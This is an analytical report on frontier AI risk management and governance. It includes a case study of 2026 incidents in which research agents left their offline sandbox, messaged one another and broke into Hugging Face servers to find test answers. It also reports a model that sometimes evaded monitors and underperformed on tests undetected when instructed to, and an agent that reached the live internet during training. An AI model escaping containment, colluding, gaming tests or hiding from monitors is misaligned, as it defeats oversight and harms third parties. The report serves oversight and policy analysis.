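*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Identification means finding and describing each risk, its sources and its possible consequences. People can start from existing lists of hazards, or ask experts and those affected what might go wrong, and they usually record the results in a risk register.

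A good register also includes the assumptions behind each entry. At the flour mill, an entry for dust explosions might assume that the extractor fan is running. If the fan breaks, anyone who reads the register can see that the entry needs to be reviewed.

An organisation has to decide what its system is for, who will use it and what counts as part of it before it can fill in a risk register. A bank that installs a chatbot to answer mortgage questions can do this fairly easily. It will list wrong interest rates and leaked account details as hazards, and it can reasonably leave out biological weapons.

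### Why general-purpose models are harder

ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of job. A frontier model has no fixed intended use, and the same model might write a wedding speech or look for weaknesses in a hospital's network. Standards therefore also ask developers to consider foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and say most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. They class this as a failure of implementation, which more effort could partly fix.

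More effort would help less with unclear boundaries, because the standards themselves fit badly there. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer of AI. But Google both produces models and provides them to others, and a hospital that trains a model further on its own records is no longer just a customer. There is also no standard way to list all the outside software and suppliers a system depends on, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that this creates blind spots where systems connect.

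Some hazards appear only when a model gets new tools. Suppose customers can connect a model to any of 20 tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment account. That allows 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A browser and a payment account may be harmless alone but together let the model send money to a fraudulent website. The developer can't examine every combination, and customers will later add tools that didn't exist when it drew up its list of hazards.

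Frontier developers partly avoid this problem by listing abilities instead of accidents. American aviation, by contrast, sets a tolerable rate for a specified kind of accident. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, which is once a century on average for a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year. A capability threshold specifies only what a model can do, so a single threshold for hacking can cover thousands of attacks that nobody has listed. However, Ziosi and colleagues argue that such thresholds often neglect the circumstances that turn an ability into harm.

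A hazard can also grow unnoticed if a developer compares each model only with the one before. If every new model raises the risk by 10%, ten models will multiply it by about 2.6, though no single comparison will look alarming. Developers don't agree on what to compare with, and some use their competitors' models.

### What OpenAI had on its list

OpenAI's hazard list is part of its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from December 2023. Under it, a model that reaches the High level for a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

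In May 2026, two months before the break-in, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the two general dangers involved, loss of control and cyberattacks.

| Event in 2026 | Was the hazard on the list? | What revealed it? | How long did the response take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | In general terms, but OpenAI did not monitor this kind of test for it | An accident, after staff had missed earlier signs | 54 days from the first unauthorised internet access to a full response |
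| New failures in a model built for long tasks, reported in July | Existing tests did not cover them | Limited use by staff | OpenAI paused access but gave no dates |
| Astra's hacking ability, August | Yes, with a written threshold | A planned evaluation | About a day from the finding to restrictions |
| Internet access during training, September | Yes | An accident | OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other work about five days later |

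### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. It had set many agents to work alone and offline, but on 12 May one left a message for the others, and on 26 May one reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool issued an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

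On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and let the tests resume. But the leaders of the response did not know about the agents' messages. By 8 July agents were back online and in contact with one another.

Over the following days, agents working on a hard test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of this happened within 13 hours. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI began its full response on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, and made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

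At AISI's faster doubling time, the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish grows by about 30% in 54 days, so rapid progress explains little of this delay. OpenAI already had the evidence in May, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. In that respect, the failure was more like the *Challenger* disaster than the problem of fast-changing technology that worried Lingenfelter.

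OpenAI had listed the hazard, but the harm came from the evaluations meant to measure it. The company had concentrated its monitoring on large training runs and on the models its staff used, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor these evaluations in the same way. It also ran them without the protections it gives customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI later estimated that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that the monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these estimates in hindsight and was itself responsible for the test, but they suggest that it had most of the necessary safeguards and had not applied them.

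The test and the training had contributed too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round obstacles in ways their instructions did not allow. OpenAI has since started rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

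Outsiders could check some of this account. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of a report by three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the break-in. A regulator had less scope to check it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty did not cover the model that did most of the damage, because that model was never put on the market.

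Anthropic and Meta also missed the hazard. In the weeks after the attack, both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI handled another unlisted hazard better that month. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it published on 20 July, describes a model trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff used the model, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests. The cycle should handle surprises this way, and it worked here because OpenAI had kept the number of users small.

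### Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

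The company had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The company had listed this hazard in advance, found it through a planned test, and already set out the required response in the framework.

The ability may have existed some time before the test. OpenAI says Astra was not the model in the Hugging Face incident. But Axios reports that on 19 July another model from the same family gained administrator rights inside OpenAI's systems. If that model was about as capable as Astra, the ability existed at least 18 days before OpenAI recognised it.

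On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI cited both Hugging Face and Astra as reasons for slowing down, although *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

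The accident probably did more than the planned test to bring about the pause. OpenAI later described the two weeks as following the Hugging Face incident, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The timing remains uncertain because OpenAI did not answer Reuters' question about when the slowdown had begun (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

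Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. The company is therefore aiming to respond within about an hour, compared with the 54 days it took in the summer.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. The framework permits the release if the company judges that its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

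The evidence for that judgement was mixed. In tests modelled on the July incident, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. When testers tried to get round the models' refusals, Astra turned down 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, up from 59% for Sol. If the attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI had other filters behind the refusals and limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

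Monitoring became less dependable at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. Still, the company had made this kind of monitoring central to its response to the events of July, and its next major model was harder to monitor.

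### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training reached the live internet and a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant the agent to use only a stored copy of the web. The company stopped that run, and about five days later it extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

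OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

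OpenAI had strengthened its internet restrictions only weeks earlier, so it almost certainly knew about this hazard. Even so, an accident revealed the gap before a planned test did. Because the company had written down its assumptions, it could see which part of its argument had failed, which made the response easier. OpenAI also stopped other work that relied on the same restrictions, which it had not done when staff saw the first signs in May.

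Hours before it announced the wider pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. According to Condon, the agents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. But the company was still reviewing the summer's incidents in late September, after it had finished its first pause and released Astra.

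On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, now without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment and that they found new paths to the internet. This time the company discovered the weaknesses in a test designed to find them.

In November it set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. By then it had also published guidelines for safety cases and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

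### Whether the correction worked

OpenAI's record can support the view that the cycle worked. Every serious warning from July onwards led to a correction, and some of the corrections were expensive. The company published a detailed account of its own mistakes, let outsiders investigate and changed how it trains its models. It recognised Astra's abilities before release. In September it widened its pause within days after an incident much less harmful than the one in July. In October it found further weaknesses itself.

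On a less favourable reading, OpenAI learned only after its agents had harmed another company, although its own staff had seen the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The repeated failures are harder to excuse. Agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and did so again on 8 July, after OpenAI had repaired its systems earlier that month. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, but an agent got through in September. The two rounds of correction addressed particular weaknesses but did not make the restriction reliable.

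The essay *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". This criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI's account identifies several kinds of misaligned behaviour and describes new training to reduce them. But while a company can repair a network in days, it may need a new generation of models to find out whether better training has worked. A model in development may also not have finished its safety training, so Astra's good results are weak evidence of how the next research model will behave while OpenAI is still training it.

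The evidence better fits the less favourable reading for how agents behave inside OpenAI, and the more favourable one for hacking ability, where the company had a threshold and a test. In both cases OpenAI became quicker to respond but not clearly better at anticipating where the next failure would occur. It also had the chance to learn from the July attack because Hugging Face could contain it and repair its systems.

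### How competition weighed on the decisions

OpenAI said that its stricter rules had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. It estimated that monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A competitor without such monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more of that work with the same computers. Experts told Forlini that the computing for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the lost research time probably mattered more.

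OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, did not join the pause. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause in February, and it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report, and that both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. If Anthropic was right, OpenAI's pause reflected weaker safeguards rather than greater caution. But Anthropic's models had also hacked real systems during testing, so its claim needed more evidence than its own report.

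Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company stopped all development. OpenAI kept working on its products and ran smaller training jobs during the first pause. The two pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes slow down while its competitors continue, though Anthropic's argument against pausing alone might suggest otherwise. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, while Karnofsky worried about defences that could take years to build. A company that accepts a pause this short may still refuse one that lasts a year.

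There is no direct evidence that competition made OpenAI resume too early. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because the company set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. The US government did not force the decision either. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about Astra's delay. In September President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

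Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that companies and countries needed tools to coordinate the pace of development. In September the company said it expected to have to pause again. By December it was proposing common thresholds for all developers, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

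## Designs that require proof, permission or a pause first

Under plan-do-check-act, a developer carries out its plan and then corrects whatever went wrong. Several proposals would instead bar a developer from training, using or releasing its next model until it had shown that the step was safe, obtained permission or waited for a set time. They appeal most to people who worry about irreversible harm.

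A rule that lets a developer proceed once it has good evidence can miss a sudden gain in capability, just as a review can, because both rely on the same tests. A waiting period, a limit on computing power or a halt works even when the tests are poor. But these measures hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones, and somebody eventually has to decide whether it is safe to lift them.

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | What lets the developer proceed |
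|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The next training run or release | Senior staff or outside auditors | A convincing argument that the step is safe |
| Licence | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | A government agency | Tests and safeguards that satisfy the law |
| Waiting period | A new model that advances the frontier | The developer or the law | The passage of time |
| Shared threshold | A model reaching an agreed score | Nobody has settled this | Proof that safeguards, such as monitoring, are good enough |
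| Compute cap | The amount of computing a project uses | A regulator | A decision to raise the cap |
| Agreed halt | An international agreement | The governments that sign it | Agreement that people know how to build AI safely |

### How a safety case works

A safety case has to connect test results to a specific claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its four components as scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Here is a short case for the hospital break-in imagined earlier:

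- **Scope:** One named model, released to the public with its standard tools.
- **Claim:** A criminal group that uses the model to attack a hospital will have at most a 1% chance of breaking in, even after 100 attempts.
- **Argument:** The model isn't capable of the attack.
- **Evidence:** The model failed in all 200 attempts against a copy of a hospital's network.

A careful reviewer would reject the case. After 200 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a group that made 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of breaking in at least once. To support its claim, the developer would need about 30,000 failures in a row or a further argument, for example that the hospital would notice the intruders after a few attempts.

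A good case also lists its assumptions. This one assumes that the copied network resembles a real one, that the testers gave the model good tools and that the model performed as well as it could. If somebody later finds that an assumption is false, the developer knows at once which claims it can no longer make.

The old safety case would not cover a much more capable model, so the developer would have to write a new one before release. This is an advantage over a cycle in which work continues unless a check finds a problem. But the new case could contain the same mistake as a check that missed a problem. If the testers used poor software around the model, it might fail at a task 30,000 times and still succeed for a criminal with better software.

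Safety cases are new to AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about using them for frontier models as nascent.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on 28 September 2026, during its second pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI shows new complexity at each level of capability.

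The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn gave a detailed account of the guidelines (卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). The documents have to cover three kinds of protection:

- **Training:** Staff and AI agents look for flawed tasks that would reward cheating, and staff track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment:** The company secures both the restricted environment in which the model works and the research systems that host it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
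- **Monitoring:** The monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The reviewers include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

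OpenAI's own executives decide whether OpenAI may continue, which is an obvious objection to this design. The individual vetoes partly reduce this problem. If three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, at least one would spot it seven times in eight. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they will often miss the same things. The dissent report should help, because someone is explicitly assigned to disagree. The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, access to the case, and give auditors enough access to check it.

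The guidelines would work best if a jump in capability came during reinforcement learning, when the monitors are running and an unanswered alert stops the work. The requirement as written does not cover pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reviewers could learn of a jump at that stage only after it had happened.

### Whether safety cases stop development in time

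The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published the sharpest criticism of this approach on 30 November. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks the approach would probably fail even in a stricter version than OpenAI's, in which outside auditors can halt development if a company's argument doesn't convince them.

One reason is that it may stop too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A developer could allow for this by planning to stop earlier. But Westover points out that a company can cause harm without deploying anything. If its security is poor, someone could steal its algorithms and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company always knew which deployments were dangerous.

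Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. A developer can argue that a weak model is unable to do serious harm. For a stronger model, the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't try to cause harm. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for that if the model suspects it is being tested.

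Westover expects auditors to approve weak cases, because the standards would be vague and the pressure to continue enormous. Companies would then carry on "with a stamp of approval". If auditors were strict and nobody could make a convincing case, they would never approve a dangerous model, and the rule would amount to a halt.

Some evidence supports this prediction. Karnofsky felt great pressure at Anthropic to find that models had not crossed its thresholds, and OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating. But OpenAI has sometimes held a model back. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety requirements, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' proposals. So safety rules can delay a release, but no company has yet abandoned a valuable model because it couldn't write a convincing case.

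Westover also argues that competitors will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. And if a dangerous result would block a release, a company has less reason to run the tests most likely to reveal danger.

Safety cases are still useful despite the critique, because writing one forces a developer to state its assumptions, as in the hospital example. Westover also agrees that risk assessment should help set the pace. But the critique is a good reason not to rely on safety cases as the only brake.

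### Licences and American practice

A licence moves the decision from the company to the state. A developer would need permission before it trained, used or released a frontier model, just as a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to this. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlines five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains what they would require:

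- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
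- Models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security could not be trained further or deployed.

OpenAI also wants binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for common tests, independent assessments and shared measures of how far AI has automated its own development. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, discusses OpenAI's June blueprint for such rules alongside a bipartisan draft bill (the Great American AI Act) and an executive order the White House issued the day before the blueprint.

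That order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

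Under a formal licence, a developer would know in advance what evidence it needs and which agency will judge it. The American system is less predictable. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Yet officials with broad powers can act against a danger that no rule covers, which could be valuable after a sudden gain in capability. They can also act for political reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference when the criteria are secret.

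The 30 days of early access would not cover the most dangerous weeks for some models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its analysis, so a government that saw such a model a month before release could be too late to prevent an accident inside the company. Amodei's version also covers internal use and training. But a regulator that licenses a training run has to rely on a forecast, because the model doesn't exist yet, and current forecasts are least reliable for sudden gains. If the regulator instead licenses the finished model, it can test the model, but only after the ability exists.

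The most common objection is that licensing protects large companies from small ones. David Sacks, a former White House official responsible for AI, accused Anthropic of this after Amodei's essay appeared. According to InfoQ, Sacks says that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists applies to models trained with 10^25 operations, while today's leading models use about 10^27. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Sacks argues that because the draft counts later training toward the total, a start-up that adapted an open model trained with 10^25 operations would face audits, embedded evaluators and the risk of a court-ordered suspension.

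Amodei replies that the rules he wants apply only to frontier companies or fall mainly on them, and Lehane would limit them to a handful of well-funded laboratories. If they mean this, a threshold of 10^25 operations is hard to defend today, because it would burden small companies. But a high threshold would miss dangerous models later. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter each year. A model trained with 10^25 operations would then match today's 10^27 model in a little over three years. A law based on computing alone would therefore need regular revision or a direct test of ability.

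### Waiting before the next model

Amodei first called for a slower pace in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers have to slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

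On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would bar a developer from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the model's first 60 to 90 days. A regulator could extend the period. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work.

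The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident caused the delay and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

Unusually, a waiting period can help even when nobody knows what is dangerous about the new model. If a jump in capability gives the model an ability that no test covers, the delay still gives evaluators more time to find it before the model helps to build its successor. Fourteen days is about as long as METR needs for one time-horizon measurement, while 60 to 90 days would leave room for the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice recommends for most evaluations.

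A 14-day wait slows progress very little. The table compares the newest model with one that researchers may use because its wait has just ended. It assumes that the length of software tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate.

| Waiting period | Proposed by | Length of task the newest model can finish, compared with the permitted one |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 1.1 times |
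| 60 days | Amodei, as a legal minimum | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | Amodei, as the upper end of that range | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Westover, as a stopgap | 3.2 times |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to Anthropic's plan for this reason. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

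Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He argues that it already rules out the tightest loop, in which a model begins to improve its successor as soon as it is trained. That seems right, but the main benefit of the wait is extra time for testing, and it won't give society much longer to prepare.

The wait also leaves two decisions to Anthropic. The company decides whether a model advances the frontier, so a misleading test could exempt a model that should have waited. It also decides what counts as safety research, though some work, such as teaching a model to follow complicated instructions, might make the model both safer and more capable. Evaluators inside the company could check its decisions against records of how staff used the model.

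### Thresholds shared by all developers

A company that waits alone may fall behind. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Management system standards already require similar measures. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

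On 30 November, OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits would rise as safety improved. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

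OpenAI wants a measure that every company can use to set the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Its logarithm is the loss that scaling laws describe. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI published its own figures for the first time. On the logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while the latest models score below 0.8. InfoQ adds that GPT-4 scored about 0.91.

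A major advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that developers can already forecast loss, so a company can predict when it will reach a threshold and prepare safeguards beforehand. But dangerous abilities may be harder to predict. Pachocki says that once OpenAI's researchers began using a model with a score of about 0.76, it solved one open mathematical problem after another. If the companies had set thresholds at 0.80 and 0.70, that change would have fallen between them and triggered no new check.

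Perplexity can also miss gains from reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning. Pachocki wants to combine it with other measurements, but that brings back the problem of models outgrowing their tests. He also thinks AI might help produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Then even perplexity could suddenly fall faster than its old trend.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI could fairly reply that a permanent limit would make no sense if safeguards improved. But it has not said where the first threshold lies, what evidence would meet it or who would judge that evidence, so a company could accept the principle without changing anything.

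Such agreements also raise a legal problem, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

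If the law set the threshold, companies would not have to agree on it among themselves, and it would bind even those that refused to join a private pact. Legislation is therefore a better way to set shared limits than a pact, provided that lawmakers can update the limits as fast as the models change.

### Limits on computing power

A compute cap sets a maximum number of operations for training a model, or limits how much computing a company can use for AI research. A regulator can check the amount without understanding the model, so the check still works if the model hides its abilities or the tests are saturated.

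Very large training runs are also hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 100-day run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 chips. Inspectors could look for signs of that many chips in sales records, buildings and electricity use. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period needs only about 2,900, which a company could more easily conceal among its ordinary work. Verification works best for the largest models, and gets harder as better algorithms make models trained with less computation dangerous.

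A cap on training compute would prevent a jump in capability that came from a sudden increase in compute, but not one that came from a new method. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10^27 operations could, after two years, train a model that would have needed 16 times as many at the start. The developer could also give existing models better tools or more computing time for each task.

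Limiting research computing addresses part of this weakness, because researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. Westover suggests cutting it to zero, or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. In Cotra's rough model, researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so a cut to 10% would slow algorithmic progress to about a third of its previous pace if labour stayed the same. A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity would cancel the effect. Anthropic's staff already report about a twelvefold gain from AI, so a 10% limit might only return algorithmic progress to roughly its pace before AI began to help.

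Such a cap would also limit useful work, since the same experiments might lead to a safer model or a better medical tool. A regulator could exempt safety research, but it would have to decide which projects qualify, as Anthropic does with its waiting period. That might be worth the trouble if the alternative is trusting tests that developers themselves no longer find informative.

### An internationally agreed halt

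In the long term, Westover prefers an international ban on AI development until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely. It is the only design here that would stop companies from training stronger models, rather than limiting how fast or under what conditions they do it. The ban would remove most opportunities for sudden jumps in capability, although new software could still make existing models more capable.

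Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits and believes that people can build it safely. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the United States stopped alone and China continued at the same pace, that lead would be gone within a year. But Karnofsky thought some of the necessary defences might take years to build.

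Westover replies that the American lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American work and would slow down if American progress did. The United States would therefore lose less by halting briefly on its own, but it would still need an agreement. If talks on a ban failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time. That would be dangerous and would probably make a later agreement harder.

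Governments have taken only small steps so far. Amodei welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, describes international standards that OpenAI proposed after talks between the two countries. The standards, set out in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, include common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. A halt would require far more, because each country would have to let others inspect its data centres or find another way to prove that it had stopped.

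A halt could also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose it lasts two years, during which chipmakers quadruple the available computing each year and researchers improve algorithms at the same rate. The first developer to resume could train a model with the equivalent of 256 times as much computing as the last model before the halt. Even the best forecasting method in 2026 had predicted an ability across only a hundredfold gap in computing, and that ability was school mathematics rather than anything dangerous.

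Governments could avoid much of that leap by limiting chip production during the halt and raising the permitted size of models in small steps afterwards. Someone would have to test the new model at each step before allowing the next. This testing would require better tests than developers have now, so a halt would be most useful if researchers spent it building them.

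## Designs that watch continuously and limit the damage

A developer can also accept that some gains in capability will surprise it, and try to limit the damage. It can watch its models constantly and stop them quickly, or give a powerful new model to defenders before anyone else. Governments and companies can strengthen the hospitals, networks and other systems that a dangerous model might harm. Most of this work can start before anyone knows which ability will come next.

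People still have to notice trouble and act on it. OpenAI can now stop a model within 35 seconds of an order, but its staff might need half an hour to decide whether to give one. A hospital might take months to install a patch that a software company wrote in a day.

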